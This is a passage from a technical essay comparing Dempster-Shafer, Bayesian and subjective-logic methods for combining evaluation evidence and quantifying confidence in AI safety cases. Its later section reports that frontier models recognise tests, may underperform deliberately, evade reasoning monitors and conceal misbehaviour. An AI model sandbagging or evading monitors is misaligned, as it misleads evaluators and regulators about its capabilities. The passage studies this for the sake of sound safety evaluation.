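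That restriction is justified because Dempster's rule already takes the disagreement into account. Before the analyst sees the reports, the chance that both evaluators are reliable is 0.99 × 0.99, or about 0.98. The conflict removes nearly all of that chance, leaving only 0.005 after normalising. An analyst who also increased the discount because of the disagreement would count it twice. However, the rule cannot show that the original 99% estimate was poor.

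Critics find the defence too convenient. *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* asks what an analyst should do when nobody has assessed the sources' reliability but an important decision cannot wait. *DSmT* objects that Haenni's version of the defence discounts the sources because they conflict, although Zadeh had assumed that they were fully reliable. But if they are fully reliable, certainty in High is correct, however surprising it looks. The first criticism is stronger, because the result depends heavily on the discount, and evaluators often have no record from which to estimate it.

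#### Keeping the conflict visible

Smets's version of the rule skips the normalising step and keeps the conflict as a separate mass that belongs to no conclusion. In the running example, the masses are then 0.12 on D, 0.43 on not D, 0.27 uncommitted and 0.18 in conflict. Readers can see how much the two tests disagreed, and can still get Dempster's result by dividing the other three masses by 0.82.

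He interpreted this mass as a sign that the true answer might be missing from the list of possibilities. This warning is useful in the running example, because the simplified "not D" leaves out models that succeed in 1% or 2% of attempts. A model with a 1% success rate would fail all 40 attempts with probability 0.67, and it could well score high on the knowledge test. The interpretation makes less sense for Low, High and Critical if those levels cover the whole scale. In that case, a conflict of 0.9999 more likely means that one of the evaluators is wrong.

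The combination rules treat the disagreement about levels very differently. The table includes a rule by Dubois and Prade, which assigns each conflicting product to the pair of levels that produced it.

| Rule | High | Low or Critical | Low or High | High or Critical | Uncommitted | Conflict |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Dempster | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Smets, without normalising | 0.0001 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9999 |
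| Yager | 0.0001 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9999 | 0 |
| Dubois and Prade | 0.0001 | 0.9801 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 | 0 | 0 |

Less extreme masses produce the same pattern. *Adaptative combination rule and proportional conflict redistribution rule for information fusion* compares the rules on an example in which two sources each assign 0.9 to a different option and 0.1 to the same third option. Dempster's rule still makes the third option certain, while Yager's rule gives it 0.01 and leaves 0.99 uncommitted.

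Smets's rule never moves mass out of conflict, so a third evaluator with excellent evidence could affect only the remaining 0.0001. *DSmT* criticises both Smets's rule and Dempster's for failing to respond to new sources once conflict is high. An evaluator who uses Bayes' rule has the same problem after giving High a probability of 1, because no later result that is possible under High can lower it.

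#### Changing the assumption

According to *Zadeh Example*, Haenni argued in 2005 that the strange result comes from how Zadeh modelled the situation, not from the rule. In the tutorial's own model, each doctor considers only two diseases, and the patient has a disease that at least one doctor has diagnosed.

Applying Dempster's rule to this model gives the masses in the last row of the table above. In terms of capability levels, these put 0.98 on "Low or Critical" and give High a plausibility of only 0.02, which is a sensible summary of two confident evaluators who contradict each other. But the new model assumes that at least one source is right, whereas the original assumed that both were, which is why the disjunctive rule gives the same masses. The result shows that Dempster's rule can produce a reasonable answer from a more realistic model, but it doesn't show that the original answer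 was reasonable.

Zadeh and Ralescu (2013), in *On the Combinability of Evidence in the Dempster-Shafer Theory*, conclude that some sources should not be combined by Dempster's rule. They picture each source as a column in a table where each row is an individual case and each entry is what the source supports in that case. Two sources are combinable only if such a table could exist without a contradiction in any row. The two evaluators are not combinable, because 99% of the rows would have Low in the first evaluator's column, and no entry in the second evaluator's column is compatible with Low.

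The running example passes, since the 61% of rows that support "not D" and the 30% that support "D" need not overlap. The test is very strict, because strong evidence on both sides would fail it. In the earlier example of a disputed model, the two results of 0.82 each must overlap in at least 64% of rows. Bayes' rule can still combine them, since their likelihood ratios of 5.5 and 1/5.5 cancel out.

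### Counting the same failures twice

Sources that agree can be more misleading than sources that conflict. Suppose a developer's team and an outside institute each report 40 failures from the same 40 attempts. Each report alone puts 0.61 on not D and leaves 0.39 uncommitted. An evaluator who mistook the reports for independent evidence and applied Dempster's rule would multiply the uncommitted masses, lowering Pl(D) from 0.39 to 0.15. Five reports of the same attempts would lower it to 0.009 without any new testing.

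Bayesian updating leads to the same error if the evaluator treats one piece of evidence as two. The evaluator would apply the likelihood ratio of 0.39 twice, and with a prior of 0.5 the probability of D would be 0.13 instead of 0.28.

Dempster's rule requires distinct evidence, meaning that no item of evidence may count twice. Denœux (2007), in *Conjunctive and Disjunctive Combination of Belief Functions*, suggests that this requirement may limit the rule more fundamentally than its handling of conflict does. Separate random samples meet the requirement, but the opinions of experts who share some of their experience do not. Analysts often know that two sources overlap without being able to describe how.

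#### Denœux's cautious rule

Denœux designed the cautious rule for reliable sources whose evidence may overlap. The rule is simplest for evidence that supports only one claim. Such evidence has a weight, which is the share of mass it leaves uncommitted, so a lower weight means stronger evidence. Dempster's rule multiplies the weights for the same claim, while the cautious rule takes the lowest. Each report of the 40 failures has a weight of 0.39 against D, so under the cautious rule the combined weight is still 0.39, however many copies of the report are added.

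If a report supports several claims, the analyst breaks its masses down into a weight for each claim, then takes the lowest weight for each claim across the reports. Suppose the institute's report covers both the failures and the knowledge test, while the developer's report covers only the same failures. The institute publishes combined masses of 0.14 on D, 0.52 on not D and 0.33 uncommitted. With only these two possibilities, the weight for a claim is the uncommitted mass divided by the sum of the uncommitted mass and the mass on that claim. The institute's weights are therefore 0.7 for D and 0.39 for not D, the same as for the separate tests.

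The developer's report also has a weight of 0.39 for not D and no evidence for D. The cautious rule therefore keeps the institute's weights, and the masses stay as they were after normalising. Dempster's rule would count the failures twice, assigning 0.06 to D and 0.80 to not D and leaving 0.14 uncommitted.

This makes the rule useful when an analyst has only the final masses and cannot tell which tests produced them. *Idempotent conjunctive and disjunctive combination of belief functions by distance minimization* gives wireless networks as an example of systems where information sometimes cannot be traced to its source. It recommends idempotent rules, which leave a belief function unchanged when an analyst combines it with itself.

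The cautious rule treats independent confirmation the same as a copied report. If two teams with separate set-ups each recorded 40 failures, the rule would still leave Pl(D) at 0.39, although 0.15 would be correct. It also requires every source to leave some mass uncommitted, so it cannot combine Zadeh's two evaluators unless the analyst discounts them first.

The cautious rule can also be less cautious than multiplying the masses in the ordinary way. Denœux describes two sources with five possible answers, where each source supports two overlapping pairs of answers and only one answer belongs to all the pairs. Ordinary multiplication puts 0.64 on that answer, while the cautious rule puts 0.80 on it. Breaking down the masses in this example produces weights above 1, which represent reasons not to believe a claim, and the cautious rule discards part of those reasons by taking the lowest weight.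 The running example does not have this problem because no weight exceeds 1 when the only possible answers are D and not D.

#### Modelling the common cause

An evaluator who knows what the reports share can do better than the cautious rule. Using probabilities, the evaluator can calculate the joint probability of both results if D is true, counting any common cause of failure only once.

Suppose the second team makes 40 new attempts with the first team's set-up. Both teams' failures could then have a common cause, because there is a 0.3 chance that this set-up would miss the capability. If the set-up works, a model with a 5% success rate fails all 80 attempts with probability 0.95^80, or 0.017. The probability that both teams see only failures is therefore 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.017, or 0.31.

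The teams might also share only part of the set-up. Suppose they use the same tools, which have a 0.2 chance of being unsuitable, but write their own prompts. If the tools are suitable, each team's prompts have a 0.125 chance of missing the capability, so each team's overall chance of eliciting it is still 0.8 × 0.875 = 0.7. The probability that both teams see only failures is then 0.25.

| What the two reports share | Correct likelihood ratio | Probability of D with a prior of 0.5 |
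|---|---:|---:|
| The same 40 attempts | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| The whole set-up, but not the attempts | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| The tools, but not the prompts or attempts | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Nothing | 0.15 | 0.13 |

Dempster's rule gives a plausibility of 0.15 in every row, and the cautious rule gives 0.39. Each value is correct in only one row. In the two middle rows, Dempster's rule overstates the evidence against D, and the cautious rule understates it. An evaluator who fears missing a real capability would prefer to understate that evidence.

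An evaluator who uses belief functions can still use the correct figures. For instance, if the two reports share the whole set-up, the evaluator can treat them as a single test with 80 failures and put 0.69 on not D. But this requires the same knowledge of the set-up as the probabilistic calculation. When that knowledge is missing, someone using probabilities can also report the range from 0.15 to 0.39, or follow the cautious rule and count only the stronger report.

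### Problems that Bayes' rule does not have

Bayes' rule gives one answer once the evaluator has chosen a prior and the likelihoods. With belief functions, the evaluator must also choose a combination rule, so two people who agree on every mass can still get different results. *Evidence combination for a large number of sources* (2017) matches Dempster's rule to reliable and independent sources, the disjunctive rule to cases where at least one source is reliable, and the cautious rule or a plain average to dependent sources. According to Cuzzolin, the choice remains controversial because it depends on how reliable and independent the sources are, which analysts can rarely find out. He suggests working with intervals of belief functions instead of choosing a single rule.

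A Bayesian needs the same knowledge to calculate the likelihoods, so the difficulty is not specific to belief functions. Naming a rule may even make the assumption easier to notice. But some of the rules have defects. Yager's, for example, can give different answers depending on the order in which the results arrive.

For example, suppose the model also does well on a second, independent knowledge test, which again supports D to degree 0.3. Yager's rule puts 0.25 on D if the evaluator combines the failures with the first knowledge test and then adds the second, but 0.20 if the evaluator combines the two knowledge tests first and then adds the failures. The evaluator can avoid this dependence on order by multiplying all the masses first and moving the conflict only at the end, which gives 0.20. Dempster's rule, the cautious rule and Bayes' rule each give the same result in any order.

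Wang (1994), in *A Defect in Dempster-Shafer Theory*, goes further and argues that the theory contradicts itself. The theory treats known chances as a kind of belief function and allows Dempster's rule to combine belief functions based on distinct evidence. Suppose two laboratories each try the set-up on their own 100 reference models, with no models in common, and each brings out the capability in 70 of them. Their evidence is distinct, and both would put 0.7 on "the set-up will work" and 0.3 on "it will not". Dempster's rule combines these masses into 0.84 for "the set-up will work", although the laboratories agree that the chance is 0.7.

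With Bayes' rule, the evaluator would pool the data into 140 successes out of 200 and keep an estimate of 0.7. Multiplying the two chances as if they were likelihoods would also give 0.84, but probability theory distinguishes chances from likelihoods, which gives the evaluator a reason not to do this. A mass of 0.7 looks the same whether it is a measured frequency or the strength of one piece of evidence, so the evaluator has to record which it is.

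## Carrying uncertain evidence through a safety case

A decision to release a model depends on many claims besides the result of one test. A developer can connect these claims in a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The main claim rests on narrower claims, and the narrowest rest on evidence such as test results. The 40 failures would be evidence for one of these narrow claims, and any doubt about them affects every claim that rests on it.

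### Inability arguments

In an inability argument, the developer claims that the system is safe because it cannot cause the harm, even without safeguards. Other safety cases accept that the system may have the ability. In a control argument, the developer claims that safeguards prevent the harm, and in a trustworthiness argument, that people can trust the system not to cause it.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines an inability argument about cyber misuse. The argument's main claim is that deploying the system does not pose an unacceptable cyber risk. Two narrower claims support it. The first is that the system would not help attackers with conventional attacks in any realistic setting, and the second is that it creates no risk of new kinds of attack.

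In the running example, the safety claim is "not D", so the earlier labels are reversed. The 0.61 on not D is now belief in the safety claim, and any mass on D is disbelief. The 40 failures support the claim only if the set-up would have brought out the capability if the model had it. Barrett and colleagues call such a condition a side-claim.

They call a doubt about any part of the argument a defeater and distinguish three types. A rebutting defeater is evidence against the claim itself, such as the model's high score on the knowledge test. An undermining defeater is a doubt about the quality of the evidence, for example if the testers kept poor records of the 40 attempts. An undercutting defeater is a doubt about the step from the evidence to the claim, such as the 0.3 chance of a faulty set-up.

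Barrett and colleagues follow Assurance 2.0, a method for building and checking safety cases. Until the developer resolves a defeater or accepts it as a residual doubt, the affected claim is "unsupported", and so is every claim above it. A claim becomes "false" only if the developer confirms a defeater that directly negates it. These labels distinguish lack of support from disbelief but do not show degrees of either. A 0.3 chance of a faulty set-up and a 0.01 chance would both leave the main claim unsupported.

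### Multiplying confidence and adding doubts

Assurance 2.0 also offers two ways to calculate confidence in a claim. In the product method, the analyst multiplies together the confidence in each claim and side-claim that directly supports it. In the sum of doubts method, the analyst adds up the doubts about those supporting claims and side-claims, where each doubt is 1 minus the confidence, and subtracts the total from 1 to get a lower bound on the confidence in the original claim.

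Barrett and colleagues tried both methods on a fragment of the cyber case, the claim that the developer would detect a new type of attack and take the system offline within seven days. The fragment concerns the response to an incident, not a capability test, and they chose its numbers only for illustration. Three claims rest directly on evidence:

- Monitoring detects every new type of attack within one day (0.6).
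- The developer updates the safety case within five days of detection (0.9).
- The developer takes the system offline within one day of the main safety claim becoming false (0.8).

Multiplying these three values gives 0.43. The fragment also has four side-claims, such as the condition that the three activities follow one another without delay. Including them lowers the product to 0.2. The doubts about the three claims add up to 0.7, and subtracting that from 1 leaves a confidence of 0.3. Adding the doubts about the side-claims brings the total above 1, so the result is negative and Barrett and colleagues round it up to 0.

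To reach 95% confidence in the fragment, each of its seven components would need about 99.3% confidence if all were equal. Both methods give this figure, since 0.993^7 is about 0.95 and seven doubts of 0.7% add up to about 5%. A full safety case has many more components, so each would need even higher confidence.

An open evaluation result falls far short of this. Suppose "not D" replaced one of the seven components and the other six each had 99.3%. The product method requires a probability for not D, so the answer depends on the prior. With a prior for D of 0.1, the probability of not D after the 40 failures is 0.96 and the overall confidence is 0.92. With a prior of 0.5, these fall to 0.72 and 0.69, and with a prior of 0.9, to 0.22 and 0.21. These figures already include the doubt about elicitation, so also multiplying by 0.7 for the side-claim would count that doubt twice.

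A low result is also ambiguous. Barrett and colleagues explain that a confidence of 0 means no confidence that the argument adequately supports the claim. It does not mean that the developer would take more than seven days to respond. Similarly, when the product is 0.2, the other 0.8 could reflect missing evidence or evidence that the claim is false, and a reader cannot tell which from the number.

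#### What the two methods assume

Both methods assume that the logic of the safety case is sound and that a claim holds only if everything beneath it holds. The product method also assumes that the supporting claims are independent. Barrett and colleagues doubt this for their own fragment, because monitoring and shutdown might share staff and budget. They also list independence as an assumption of the sum of doubts, but that bound is valid whether or not the claims are independent.

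Neither method lets the analyst give important claims more weight. Every additional uncertain claim also lowers the result, so a thorough safety case can score lower than a superficial one. Assurance 2.0 lets analysts adjust the numbers by hand to compensate, but Barrett and colleagues warn that such adjustments are subjective and make assessments harder to reproduce.

Barrett and colleagues consider belief functions more flexible. An analyst can assign mass to a group of claims without dividing it among them, and keep uncertainty separate from disbelief. The analyst can also represent alternatives, where one of several claims is enough, and claims that complement or duplicate each other. However, Barrett and colleagues did not apply belief functions to the cyber case, so they provide no evidence that doing so would give more accurate results.

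### Subjective logic

Subjective logic, which Audun Jøsang developed, is a form of belief-function theory with rules for passing belief from one claim to another. It describes an analyst's view of a claim as an "opinion" made up of four numbers. Belief, disbelief and uncertainty add up to 1 and correspond to the masses for the claim, against it and uncommitted. The fourth number is the base rate, the probability that the analyst would give the claim without any evidence. The base rate determines how much of the uncertainty counts towards the claim when the analyst needs a single probability:

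probability = belief + base rate × uncertainty

After the 40 failures, the opinion on D has a belief of 0, a disbelief of 0.61 and an uncertainty of 0.39. With a base rate of 0.5, the formula gives D a probability of 0.20, while Bayes' rule gives 0.28 with the same prior. The formula's result is too low because it leaves the disbelief at 0.61. Correcting for Levi's objection with this prior lowers the disbelief to 0.44 and raises the uncertainty to 0.56, half of which is 0.28.

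#### Turning counts into opinions

Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, give the standard formulas for building an opinion from r favourable and s unfavourable observations:

belief = r / (r + s + W)

disbelief = s / (r + s + W)

uncertainty = W / (r + s + W)

W is the prior weight, which controls how quickly uncertainty shrinks as observations accumulate. Analysts usually set it to 2 for a claim that is either true or false.

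If a success counts as favourable, the 40 failures give a belief of 0, a disbelief of 40/42, or 0.95, and an uncertainty of 0.05. These values are about the claim "the next attempt succeeds", though an evaluator could easily mistake the disbelief for a disbelief in D. A model with a 5% success rate fails 95% of the time, so a disbelief of about 0.95 that the next attempt succeeds is compatible with D. After 50 successes in 1,000 attempts, the disbelief would also be 0.95, although the observed success rate would be exactly at the threshold.

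To reach a conclusion about D, the evaluator can use the probability distribution that corresponds to the opinion. With a base rate of 0.5 and W = 2, this distribution is the same as the one obtained by updating a uniform prior on the same observations. It therefore gives D the same probability of 0.12 and has the same drawback of giving D a probability of 0.95 before any testing, even though the opinion's uncertainty is then 1.

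The formulas also assume that the test is sound. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, faced this problem when assessing software that detects traffic cones at roadworks. The software found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives a belief of 0.956 and an uncertainty of only 0.0008. Herd and colleagues added uncertainty for doubts about the quality of the dataset, which counts of hits and misses can't reveal. The 40 failures need a similar correction for elicitation. Discounting by 0.7 lowers the disbelief from 0.95 to 0.67, but the opinion is still about the next attempt.

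Counts solve the problem that Wang raised, in which Dempster's rule turns two laboratories' matching estimates of 0.7 into 0.84. Cumulative fusion, an operation in subjective logic, adds the counts from independent sources. For the two laboratories, it gives 140 successes and 60 failures, so the belief is 0.69 and the uncertainty is 0.01. The estimate stays close to 0.7 while the uncertainty falls.

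### An operation for each link

Herd, Heinemann and colleagues update selected claims as new counts arrive. Herd, Kelly and colleagues assign an operation to every link in a safety argument, so that an analyst can calculate an opinion on the main claim from opinions on the evidence. The analyst uses an "and" operation if a claim requires all of its supporting claims, and an "or" operation if any one of them is enough. When several pieces of evidence concern the same claim, the analyst fuses them, using different operations for independent and dependent evidence.

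Linking a single piece of evidence to a claim requires two further opinions, one on the claim if the evidence holds and one on the claim if it does not. In one example, the opinion on the evidence is 0.9 belief, 0 disbelief and 0.1 uncertainty. The claim gets 0.95 belief and 0.05 uncertainty if the evidence holds, and full disbelief if it does not.

The calculated opinion on the claim is 0.86 belief (0.9 × 0.95), 0 disbelief and 0.14 uncertainty. Most of the uncertainty comes from the evidence and the rest from the link. Disbelief stays at zero because the analyst had no disbelief in the evidence. After similar steps through the whole example, the main claim has 0.74 belief, 0.05 disbelief and 0.21 uncertainty. As in the cyber case, the inputs are illustrative.

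#### When a failed test counts as danger

The choice of full disbelief matters a lot in the running example. The premise is that the set-up works, with belief 0.7 and disbelief 0.3. If it works, the 40 failures give the safety claim a belief of 0.87 and leave 0.13 uncertain. If it does not, the failures provide no evidence, so the opinion on the safety claim should be full uncertainty. The operation then gives 0.61 belief, 0 disbelief and 0.39 uncertainty, the same masses as before.

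With full disbelief instead, the result is 0.61 belief, 0.30 disbelief and 0.09 uncertainty. The 0.3 chance that the test was useless now counts as evidence that the model is dangerous. Herd and colleagues describe full disbelief as a conservative choice, and it does not make the model look safer. But it could mislead a regulator into thinking that the testers had found signs of the capability, when the problem is a weak test.

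Disbelief and uncertainty are easy to confuse. For example, when Herd and colleagues test how an assumption affects the main claim, they call one case "full uncertainty" but give it a disbelief of 1 and an uncertainty of 0.

#### Belief in an untested claim

The "and" operation can also create belief that the evidence does not support. When both base rates are 0.5, the belief that two independent claims are both true is:

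b₁b₂ + (b₁u₂ + u₁b₂)/3

Here b is the belief in each claim and u is the uncertainty about it. Suppose a developer is certain that a model would not help with conventional attacks, but has no evidence about whether it would help with new kinds of attack. The belief in the first claim, that it would not help with conventional attacks, is 1. The uncertainty about the second, that it would not help with new kinds, is also 1. The formula gives a belief of 1/3 that both claims are true, even though the belief in the second claim alone is 0. An ordinary belief function would give a belief of 0 that both are true.

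This happens because the operation preserves probabilities. The first claim has a probability of 1 and the second has 0.5, so the probability that both are true must be 0.5. The operation reaches this value by converting some of the uncertainty into belief. This doesn't affect an analyst who only wants a probability, but one who reports the belief separately would suggest that there is evidence for a claim that nobody has tested.

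Herd and colleagues acknowledge two other difficulties. Several operations assume that the evidence is independent, but in safety arguments it often isn't, for example when several measurements use the same dataset. Larger arguments also require the analyst to supply more opinions for the links.

#### Updating the case after release

A safety case may need to change once people start using the system. In the method of Herd, Heinemann and colleagues, belief in a claim grows gradually while monitoring finds no violations. When a violation occurs, the method immediately moves some of that belief to disbelief. The method departs from Bayesian updating so that the safety case reacts quickly to signs of danger.

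Reacting quickly is even more important for an inability argument. If a model succeeded once after 2,000 failures, the counting formulas would still give a disbelief of 0.999 in "the next attempt succeeds". Yet that one success, if genuine, would disprove the claim that the model cannot do the task.

### A model without disbelief

Guiochet, Do Hoang and Kaaniche (2015), in *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment*, use belief functions but set disbelief to zero. They assume that the lowest elements of a safety case "cannot be false", so each has a degree of confidence and the remainder is uncertainty. This simplifies the calculations. If claim A rests on B alone, the confidence in A is the confidence in B multiplied by the confidence in the link. If either of two items can support the claim, and both links are certain, confidences of 0.5 and 0.75 in the items give a confidence of 0.875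 in the claim.

The assumption suits a developer who puts only favourable evidence in the safety case, and it works when the 40 failures are the only evidence. The safety claim then gets a confidence of 0.61 and an uncertainty of 0.39, the same as with an ordinary belief function.

The 2015 model cannot represent the knowledge test's result, because it supports D and therefore counts against the safety claim. Combining both tests with Dempster's rule gave 0.52 on not D, 0.14 on D and 0.33 uncommitted. An analyst using the 2015 model could report the 0.52 but would have to treat the other 0.48 as uncertainty, which would make the evidence of danger indistinguishable from a gap in the testing.

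The safety claim has a confidence of 0 and an uncertainty of 1 both when nobody has tested the model and when the model has completed the harmful task many times. A regulator would need more testing in the first case and stronger safeguards in the second. Guiochet and colleagues would remove an element with no confidence from the argument. This is reasonable when a developer is building a case, but a reviewer who sees only the finished argument may never learn of the adverse result.

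### Whether the calculations deserve trust

Even a method that represents disbelief can produce a misleading answer. The NASA report *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) reviewed twelve methods for calculating confidence in safety arguments. Five used Bayesian networks, six used belief functions or related theories, and one used weighted averages. Graydon and Holloway looked for cases in which each method gave an implausible answer, and found such cases for nine.

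They adapted these cases from the proposers' own examples, so that nobody could blame the results on a misuse of the method. For the other three methods, including the one by Guiochet and colleagues, they had no suitable example to adapt, so the lack of a counterexample is not evidence that those methods work.

One of their counterexamples involves an argument that a system is safe because its developers have dealt with all 21 identified hazards. Some methods can hide missing or unfavourable evidence for one hazard. For example, if confidence is 1 for twenty hazards and 0 for the last, a simple average gives 0.95, although that last hazard might be enough to cause a disaster. The product method would give 0 here, but it can err in the opposite direction, giving only 0.81 when confidence is 0.99 for each hazard.

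Graydon and Holloway also found that results can depend on how broadly an analyst defines each hazard. With a simple average, splitting the twenty well-supported hazards into forty narrower ones would raise confidence from 0.95 to 0.98 without new evidence.

Graydon and Holloway found little direct evidence that any of the methods was accurate. One method's proposers had compared its results with the judgements of 31 master's students, but used the same data to set the method's parameters and to test it. Another method's proposers had surveyed 21 safety experts, 13 of whom agreed that it would lead to more accurate assessments. The survey shows that most of these experts found the method promising, but it did not test whether the method's results were correct. Graydon and Holloway concluded that these methods need further validation before anyone relies on them to approve a critical system.

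Many practitioners are sceptical too. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 people who work with safety cases, of whom 13 had a negative view of quantitative methods and only one had a positive view.

#### The replies

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who developed Assurance 2.0, expected their method to avoid these problems. According to Barrett and colleagues, this was because analysts calculate confidence only after checking that the argument is sound, and because the calculations are conservative. The soundness check is a good answer to the hidden hazard, because an argument with missing evidence would fail it. But passing the check does not show that the calculated confidence is accurate.

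Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend the product and sum of doubts methods for general use, because both give very low confidence in the main claim and largely ignore how the argument fits together (*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, 2025). Their new method calculates confidence based on why a claim has several supporting claims. If these cover separate circumstances, a gap in one leaves part of the main claim unsupported. If they address the same concern in different ways, each can make up for weaknesses in the others, and confidence can rise.

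This distinction would help with an inability argument. Two evaluations with separate set-ups could strengthen the same claim that a model lacks a capability, whereas under the product method, each one would count as another possible point of failure. The analyst would still need to know how much the set-ups had in common.

Bloomfield and Rushby argue that the new method is not vulnerable to Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples. They also defend using numbers in general, pointing out that officials planning the Bay of Pigs invasion interpreted the phrase "fair chance" in different ways. But they accept that unjustified precision can be dangerous too, citing the risk estimates that managers relied on before the Challenger disaster.

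A method that avoids the known counterexamples may still give inaccurate results. As evidence of accuracy, Graydon and Holloway ask for controlled experiments or historical studies, which would be hard to carry out for catastrophic harms that have rarely or never happened. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend their method only as an additional tool for comparing costs and confidence and for finding weak parts of an argument, after reviewers have checked its logic and searched for defeaters.

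## Where the assumptions fail in real evaluations

Probabilities and belief functions both rely on the assumptions that a test's attempts are independent, the score is settled, the claim has a fixed meaning, and the evaluator knows how reliable the set-up is. Real evaluations rarely meet all four.

A false assumption can still be good enough for a particular purpose. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) ask developers to look for the simplifications behind a safety decision and show that each is "true enough" for that decision. They tried this on two scenarios that weren't capability tests, but the same standard works for capability evaluations. A regulator can accept a simplification if correcting it would not change which safeguards the model needs.

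### Independent attempts

The 0.13 chance of 40 failures is correct only if the attempts are independent. In practice they share a model, tools and often a task, so whatever makes the model fail once may make it fail every time.

Figures from METR, a non-profit organisation that measures what AI models can do, give an idea of how strong this dependence can be. METR runs each task in its software suite six times. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5's results on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of these tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so for most of the tasks the first run would have predicted the other five.

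A standard formula from survey statistics converts dependent attempts into an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of attempts and ρ is the correlation between any two of them, which is 0 if the attempts are unrelated and 1 if they always have the same result. If GPT-5 succeeded about half the time on the mixed tasks, the correlation between two attempts at the same task was roughly 0.67. Six attempts at one task would then provide as much information about GPT-5's average success rate as 1.4 attempts at separate tasks. Sixty attempts spread over ten tasks would be equivalent to about 14 at separate tasks.

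Even a weak correlation between attempts would matter in the running example. Suppose a temporary fault in the computing service may have affected many of the 40 attempts, giving their outcomes a correlation of 0.1. The effective sample size is then 40/4.9, or 8.2, and the upper bound on the success rate rises from 7.2% to about 31%.

The formula measures uncertainty about an average, so it only roughly indicates the chance of an unbroken run of failures. The beta-binomial distribution, a common model of correlated attempts, gives that chance directly. With a correlation of 0.1 and an average success rate of 5%, the chance of 40 failures in a row is 0.45 instead of 0.13. This lowers the disbelief in D, after the discount for elicitation, from 0.61 to 0.38. With a prior of 0.5, it raises the probability of D from 0.28 to 0.38. These figures assume that the 0.7 did not already include the chance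 of such a fault. If it did, the fault would be counted twice, which would weaken the evidence too much.

Running more attempts does not solve the problem, because the effective sample size can never exceed 1/ρ. With a correlation of 0.1, even a million attempts provide less evidence than ten independent ones. To match the 59 independent failures that would rule out D, the testers would need a correlation below 0.017.

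An evaluator calculates both the probability and the belief function from the same 0.13, so neither exposes this fault. The 40 failures do not reveal it either, because identical results cannot show whether the attempts were independent. Testers would have to estimate the correlation between attempts from similar tasks on which the model sometimes succeeds.

Repeating an evaluation also doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from the choice of tasks. When METR introduced a larger task suite in January 2026, its estimate of GPT-5's ability rose by 55% and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, although the models had not changed. METR (2026) thinks that the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones. It also found that its new estimate of how fast AI is improving lies within the confidence interval of the old one. This agreement is less reassuring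 because the two suites share many tasks, whereas the interval describes how much the estimate would vary with an entirely new set.

### Failures unrelated to the capability

When Shafer discounted Betty's report about the fallen tree, he assumed that her reliability did not depend on whether the tree had fallen. An evaluator who treats 0.7 as the general reliability of the set-up similarly assumes that the set-up works equally well on models with and without the capability.

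This assumption fails if a model underperforms because it is capable. The skills that a model needs for a harmful expert task may also help it recognise a test and hold back. A set-up might then elicit full performance from 70% of weak models but only 20% of models that have the dangerous capability. The evaluator needs the second figure, because failures count against D only to the extent that a model with the capability would have succeeded.

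The table shows how the result of 40 failures depends on this number.

| Chance of elicitation if D is true | Bel(not D) | Pl(D) | Probability of D with a prior of 0.5 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.87 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| 0.9 | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| 0.7 | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.36 |
| 0.2 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |

If the chance of elicitation is 0.2 instead of 0.7, Pl(D) rises from 0.39 to 0.83, and the test provides little evidence. In this simplified example, the failures are never evidence for D, however well the model hides its ability, because a model without the capability is certain to fail.

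Bayes' rule makes the mistake easier to avoid because the evaluator must state the probability of 40 failures if D is true, which prompts them to ask how the set-up would perform on a capable model. Ordinary discounting requires only one reliability figure for the source. An extension called contextual discounting allows a different figure for each possible answer, but the evaluator has to know that it is needed.

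Once the evaluator has the right figure, a belief function shows that figure's effect more clearly than a probability does. An uncommitted mass of 0.83 can only mean that the test gave very little evidence either way, whereas a probability of 0.45 could also come from strong but conflicting results.

#### Signs that models recognise tests

By 2025, researchers had found that leading models could often distinguish a test from ordinary use. METR (2026) observed "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol, which reasoned about its evaluation environment. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI also found that the newer model was better, in some tests, at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Such monitors are one way to catch a model that underperforms on purpose.

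These findings do not establish that either model hid a dangerous capability, because a model can recognise a test and still do its best. The blogger also noticed that GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than its predecessor on the high-level biology tests and wondered whether it was underperforming deliberately. He acknowledged that his suspicion came more from a general worry than from the scores. Small declines can have ordinary causes, such as chance or a change in training priorities, and it is impossible to tell these from concealment using the scores alone.

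GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes cheated and concealed misbehaviour, and METR found it somewhat reassuring that testers could see these tendencies. If a later model showed far fewer of them, METR might become more concerned, because the model could have learned to avoid detection. A good result would then be weaker evidence of safety than the same result from a less capable model.

Further training can sometimes force a model to show what it can do. But *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* points out that this requires examples of the task done well. Testers have such examples for known kinds of software flaw, but not for a kind of attack that no human has discovered.

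The right chance of elicitation also depends on the danger in question. For misuse, testers need to elicit only what an attacker could. For loss of control, where the model might act against its developer's wishes, they must consider everything it could do on its own initiative, including abilities that no human can elicit. The same 40 failures could therefore support an elicitation chance of 0.7 in a report on misuse and a much lower one in a report on loss of control.

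### A settled score

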